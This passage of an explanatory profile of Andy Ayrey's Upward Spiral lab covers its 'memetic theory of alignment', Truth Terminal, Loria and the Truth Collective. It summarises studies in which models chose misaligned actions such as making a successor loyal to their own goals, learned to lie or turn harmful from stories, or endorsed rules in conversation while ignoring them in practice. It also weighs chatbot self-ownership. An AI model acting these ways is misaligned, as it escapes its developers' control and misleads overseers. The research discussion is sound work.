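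Press reports have put the lab's funding at $500,000 and named the backers as True Ventures, Chaotic Capital and Scott Moore. *Truth Terminal*, an undated profile on the Solana blockchain website Solana Compass, cites Walker's BBC article in saying that two venture firms and one private backer fund the lab. The profile gives no names or amount, so the $500,000 figure is less certain than the kind of backer.

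Solana Compass calls the lab "Upward Spiral Research" but doesn't explain its legal form. Venture firms normally buy shares or the right to future shares, so the lab is probably a company, not a charity. Nothing connects it legally to Constellate, which Ayrey founded during their years in design.

### The memetic theory of alignment

According to Pirate Wires, Upward Spiral is building a kind of bootcamp where AI models absorb "pro-social" values through training. The magazine calls the reasoning behind it Ayrey's "memetic theory of alignment", which starts from the claim that a language model gets its character from the ideas in its training text. Because anyone can retrain an open model, a few large labs cannot keep every AI under control. Ayrey concludes that the best protection is a large and varied population of well-meaning AIs, along with plenty of hopeful writing for future models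 to learn from, so that a harmful AI would have less influence.

In the interview with Agnew, Ayrey described this as aligning "the entire ecosystem" that produces datasets and models, because "the memes we put out into the world today become tomorrow's souls". They wanted to "spam future data sets" with text and images that "hyperstition" the best version of the future. A hyperstition is a fiction that helps make itself true. For example, a story about a trustworthy AI would be a hyperstition if later models became more trustworthy by training on it. Ayrey suggested producing "several trillion really aspirational tokens".

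Ayrey also told Agnew that they and Claude had worked through "all the bad ideas" and quickly reached the good ones, including theories of AI safety. Claude may well have helped Ayrey think, but Ayrey had spent months coaxing it towards their own interests, which makes it a poor judge of whether those theories are right.

Truth Terminal is good evidence that large labs cannot control what people do with open models. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because Ayrey could retrain Llama but not Claude 3 Opus. If dangerous abilities appear first in models whose weights companies keep private, as Anthropic does with Opus, those companies' precautions will matter more than Ayrey's theory implies.

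### Does hopeful text change a model?

The best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment by people outside Upward Spiral. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in how their training text portrayed AI. One used ordinary web text, and another used text from which the researchers had removed most discussion of AI with a list of blocked terms. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other. These documents included imitation news articles, research papers and science fiction.

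The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios and none about the rest, so they could check whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

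| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, which fits Ayrey's plan to add text instead of censoring it. The effect also lasted through the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

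There are two reasons for caution. First, these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may still act differently when carrying out a task. Second, after assistant training, the model with extra text about badly behaved AIs surprisingly did better than the one with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. If so, filling the internet with only cheerful stories about AI could be less useful than it sounds.

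Ayrey's plan also depends on whether hopeful text could outweigh everything else in a training set. The experiment is encouraging on this point, since the blocklist flagged about 9% of the ordinary text and good examples amounting to only 1% were enough to change the model's answers. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 was, 1% would be 150 billion. Three trillion tokens, a modest reading of Ayrey's "several trillion", would be twenty times as much, or about four billion documents of the experiment's average length.

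However, Tice and colleagues could put their documents straight into the training data, while Ayrey would have to publish the text and hope that AI developers collect it. Developers commonly remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and would be likely to filter out billions of machine-written stories. Upward Spiral would struggle to avoid this problem by training large models itself. Each of the experiment's four models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, that is $50,000 per model, so Upward Spiral would spend the entire reported $500,000 on training ten small models.

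The kind of text matters too. Pirate Wires reports that Upward Spiral's researchers prompt models to write about futures people might like to live in, where AI does not ruin the planet or kill anyone. The documents in the experiment were more specific. Each showed an AI making a particular decision and explained why it rejected the alternative. A story about a pleasant future may contain no such decision for a model to copy.

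Stories can affect how an assistant behaves, but the effect is hard to control. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on very short stories in which helpful characters had an odd trait, such as talking about bees when someone told them not to do something. They looked for the same trait in the assistant's ordinary conversations. In one experiment, the helpers in the stories became harmful after someone insulted them, and the assistant learned to do the same. A hopeful story could therefore teach a model something its writer did not intend. For example, if a kind AI in the story lies to people for their own good, the model may learn to lie as well as to be kind.

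*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that good values would last. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter of rules for trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship's crew, in which following the charter and making the most money always led to the same choice. When the researchers made the two conflict, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) changed to favor profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

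This result is a serious problem for a theory that begins with open models. Someone who releases a model trained on hopeful text cannot stop others from fine-tuning it, and a small amount of contrary data may be enough to reverse the text's effect. Ayrey's own chatbot shows how much 500 megabytes of data can change a model. The findings do not contradict those of Tice and colleagues, whose later training included nothing designed to oppose the good examples. Together, the two experiments suggest that text used early in training influences a model when later training does not counteract it.

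Baines and colleagues also found that the two versions of the model were almost indistinguishable in conversation. Both knew the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, although one mostly ignored it when choosing crews. Pirate Wires describes an Upward Spiral forum where Truth Terminal talks to people with backgrounds in AI consciousness research, child development and dream analysis, and reports that the chatbot now often seems "sweet" and generous. That is a good sign, but the finding by Baines and colleagues makes it weaker evidence of improvement, because how the chatbot talks is a poor guide to what it would do with real control over its money.

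### Many AIs and many values

Ayrey's argument that many AIs are safer than a few is separate from the question of whether hopeful text works. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that one bad actor would be less likely to ruin everything in a "thriving, diverse" population of AIs, and compared this to an ecosystem, where a disease that destroys one species leaves others alive.

Suppose each AI has a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous. If everyone relies on a single AI, there is a 0.1% chance that everyone has a dangerous one. If people use a thousand different AIs and the risks are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is dangerous, but it serves only a small part of the population. Ayrey's arrangement is better if the harm one AI can do is limited and the others can repair it. This may be true of propaganda, which other AIs can answer. It is much less likely to be true of an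 AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, because other AIs cannot undo an epidemic.

The risks would not be fully independent either. Few organisations can afford to train a large model, so most of the "hyper-tuned" AIs that Ayrey hopes for would be fine-tuned versions of the same few models and would share their faults.

Large populations of AI agents already exist. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) described Moltbook, a website where AI agents interact, as the first agent ecology to combine large scale with real-world messiness. Earlier demonstrations had mostly involved tens or hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands. Clark asked what would happen once agents had a cryptocurrency to trade. Moltbook makes Ayrey's picture of the future more plausible, but it does not show that such a population restrains its worst members.

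According to Pirate Wires, Upward Spiral's customers decide which values count as pro-social. An indigenous group could train an AI on its stories and oral traditions, for example, or the residents of a region could make one that looks after the local environment. But the magazine also says that the lab will generally favour ideas that value the earth's resources, human life, consent and collaboration. Most people would accept that list, but it came from the lab and limits what customers can choose. It is unclear what Upward Spiral would do if a customer wanted an AI that put jobs in a local mine ahead of the earth's resources. Within a community, the elders who hold its stories may also want different things from the AI than the younger members who use it.

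The training method works regardless of whose values go into it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) tests synthetic documents that encourage compassion towards animals. Many people would welcome an AI with that trait, but a community that depends on livestock might see it as an outsider's morality. Ayrey would presumably reply that the farmers can train their own AI. That is fair to the farmers, but under his theory many groups' values would be represented among AIs without any guarantee that those values are good.

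### Loria and the staff's experiments

Upward Spiral intends to put the theory into practice on Loria, a platform where people and AI agents talk in shared spaces. The lab can use their conversations as training data. Staff have been building tools on Loria for generating synthetic text, choosing the best of it and training a model's character. Pirate Wires reports that users will be able to see what goes into a model's training and set "evolutionary incentives" for how it develops. For example, a community might talk with its AI, mark the replies it likes and fine-tune the next version on those.

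Truth Terminal's exchanges with its followers on X formed a similar loop, but it rewarded whatever attracted attention. Ayrey wants Loria's loop to be virtuous. Letting users see the training data should help. If Ayrey is right that a coding error filled Truth Terminal's data with refusals, anyone looking through the file could have noticed. But seeing the data would not stop users from rewarding replies that amuse or flatter them.

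The Grid, a database of cryptocurrency projects, lists Loria as "In Development" but says it powers Truth Terminal and a second version of Infinite Backrooms. Solana Compass describes Loria as open-source and says it *will* power the new Infinite Backrooms, which fits better with an unfinished product. The Grid's entry may be unreliable, since it also dates Truth Terminal's founding to December 2023, before Anthropic released the model whose chats Ayrey used to train it. Neither page is dated, but Solana Compass's must be from October 2025 or later because it cites Walker's article. No published evidence yet shows that an AI trained through Loria behaves better than one trained another way.

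People other than Ayrey did some of the best-known work by the lab's staff. In 2025 a member of its technical staff co-hosted a funeral in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had retired, with Anima Labs and Janus, the researcher who had noticed the religious themes in Claude's conversations. The staff member says that more than 200 people, including employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, came to a warehouse to mourn the model, and that the hosts then staged its resurrection. The same person worked with Anima Labs on Claude Lives, a project that lets people keep talking to the retired model. Nothing suggests that Ayrey organised the funeral or Claude Lives, and both may have been side projects rather than the lab's own work.

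Another experiment by this staff member is closer to Ayrey's ideas. They swapped the user and assistant labels in a set of ChatGPT conversations, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The model now played the user, sending the first message and making demands of the person at the keyboard. Ayrey had told Agnew that language models are "world simulators" and that they produce a helpful assistant only because companies train them to. The experiment demonstrates this. Truth Terminal came from much the same reversal, since it learned Ayrey's side of the conversations with Claude.

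### The Truth Collective

In January 2025 Ayrey announced the foundation for Truth Terminal that is now known as the Truth Collective. According to ChainCatcher, the foundation was meant to manage the chatbot's wallets and intellectual property, protect it from outside interference and help it pursue its goals. Ayrey said the foundation had enough money to hire staff, give grants and buy processors. Pirate Wires adds that the foundation lets the chatbot make contracts with the help of human custodians. A custodian would have to sign for the chatbot, because the law does not treat a language model as a person who can make an agreement.

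It is unclear whether the Truth Collective fully exists in law. ChainCatcher reported in January 2025 that Truth Terminal "has established a foundation". But Solana Compass says that the BBC was still calling it a planned non-profit that October, and that the project's official wiki lists the "legal container" as in progress. Perhaps Ayrey had set up a temporary arrangement and was working on a permanent one. In many countries, an unincorporated group cannot own property in its own name. If the Collective is not incorporated, the wallets might legally belong to Ayrey or to the members of the council that approves withdrawals, whatever they all intend.

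The foundation's early decisions also raised a conflict of interest. After the private sale of Fartcoin on 21 January 2025, it spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT, which it planned to hold for the long term. Buying a coin tends to support its price, so Ayrey stood to benefit if Ayrey still owned the GOAT disclosed three months earlier. Another possible conflict is that Ayrey, according to Pirate Wires, hopes Truth Terminal will choose to become an investor and sit on Ayrey's board once it grows out of its "teenagehood". The chatbot's money would then go into Ayrey's company, based on Ayrey's own interpretation of what the chatbot wanted.

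Ayrey sees the foundation as a short-term solution and wants Truth Terminal eventually to be autonomous and own itself. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that treating the chatbot with dignity is also a way of "culture bombing the future", because later models will train on accounts of how people treated it. This applies the memetic theory to the chatbot itself. Those models will also train on accounts of the threats, scams and speculation that surrounded it, so what they learn about people may be less favourable.

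The law may be moving in Ayrey's direction. In July 2026, Delaware Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) and a co-author argued in *Fortune* that governments should "wrap AI in legal form" rather than try to ban AI agents from doing business. The article recalls a 2023 essay in *Science*, which argued that the laws of several American states do not clearly prevent an AI from running a company without a human in charge.

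Running a company, however, is different from owning oneself. A company could hold Truth Terminal's wallets and let the chatbot make its decisions, but somebody would still have to set the company up and could write its rules. Self-ownership is also harder to define for a computer file than for a person. If someone made two copies of Truth Terminal and fine-tuned one of them, it would not be obvious which one owned the money. Apart from the legal obstacles, the chatbot still cannot publish a post without Ayrey.

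### Ayrey's role in 2026

The latest dated evidence of Ayrey's activities is Walker's BBC profile of October 2025. Ayrey was then running Upward Spiral, approving Truth Terminal's posts and sharing control of its wallets with the council. Searches found no talk, interview or post by Ayrey from 2026. This is weak evidence that they have withdrawn from public life, since search engines cover posts on X badly and a small lab can work for a year without press coverage.

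Ayrey's public role has mostly been to explain Truth Terminal. Agnew introduced them as its "human operator", and the interviews with blocmates, Pirate Wires and the BBC all began from the chatbot's fame. Ayrey also founded Upward Spiral, a research lab, but its theory has received less attention than the memecoins.
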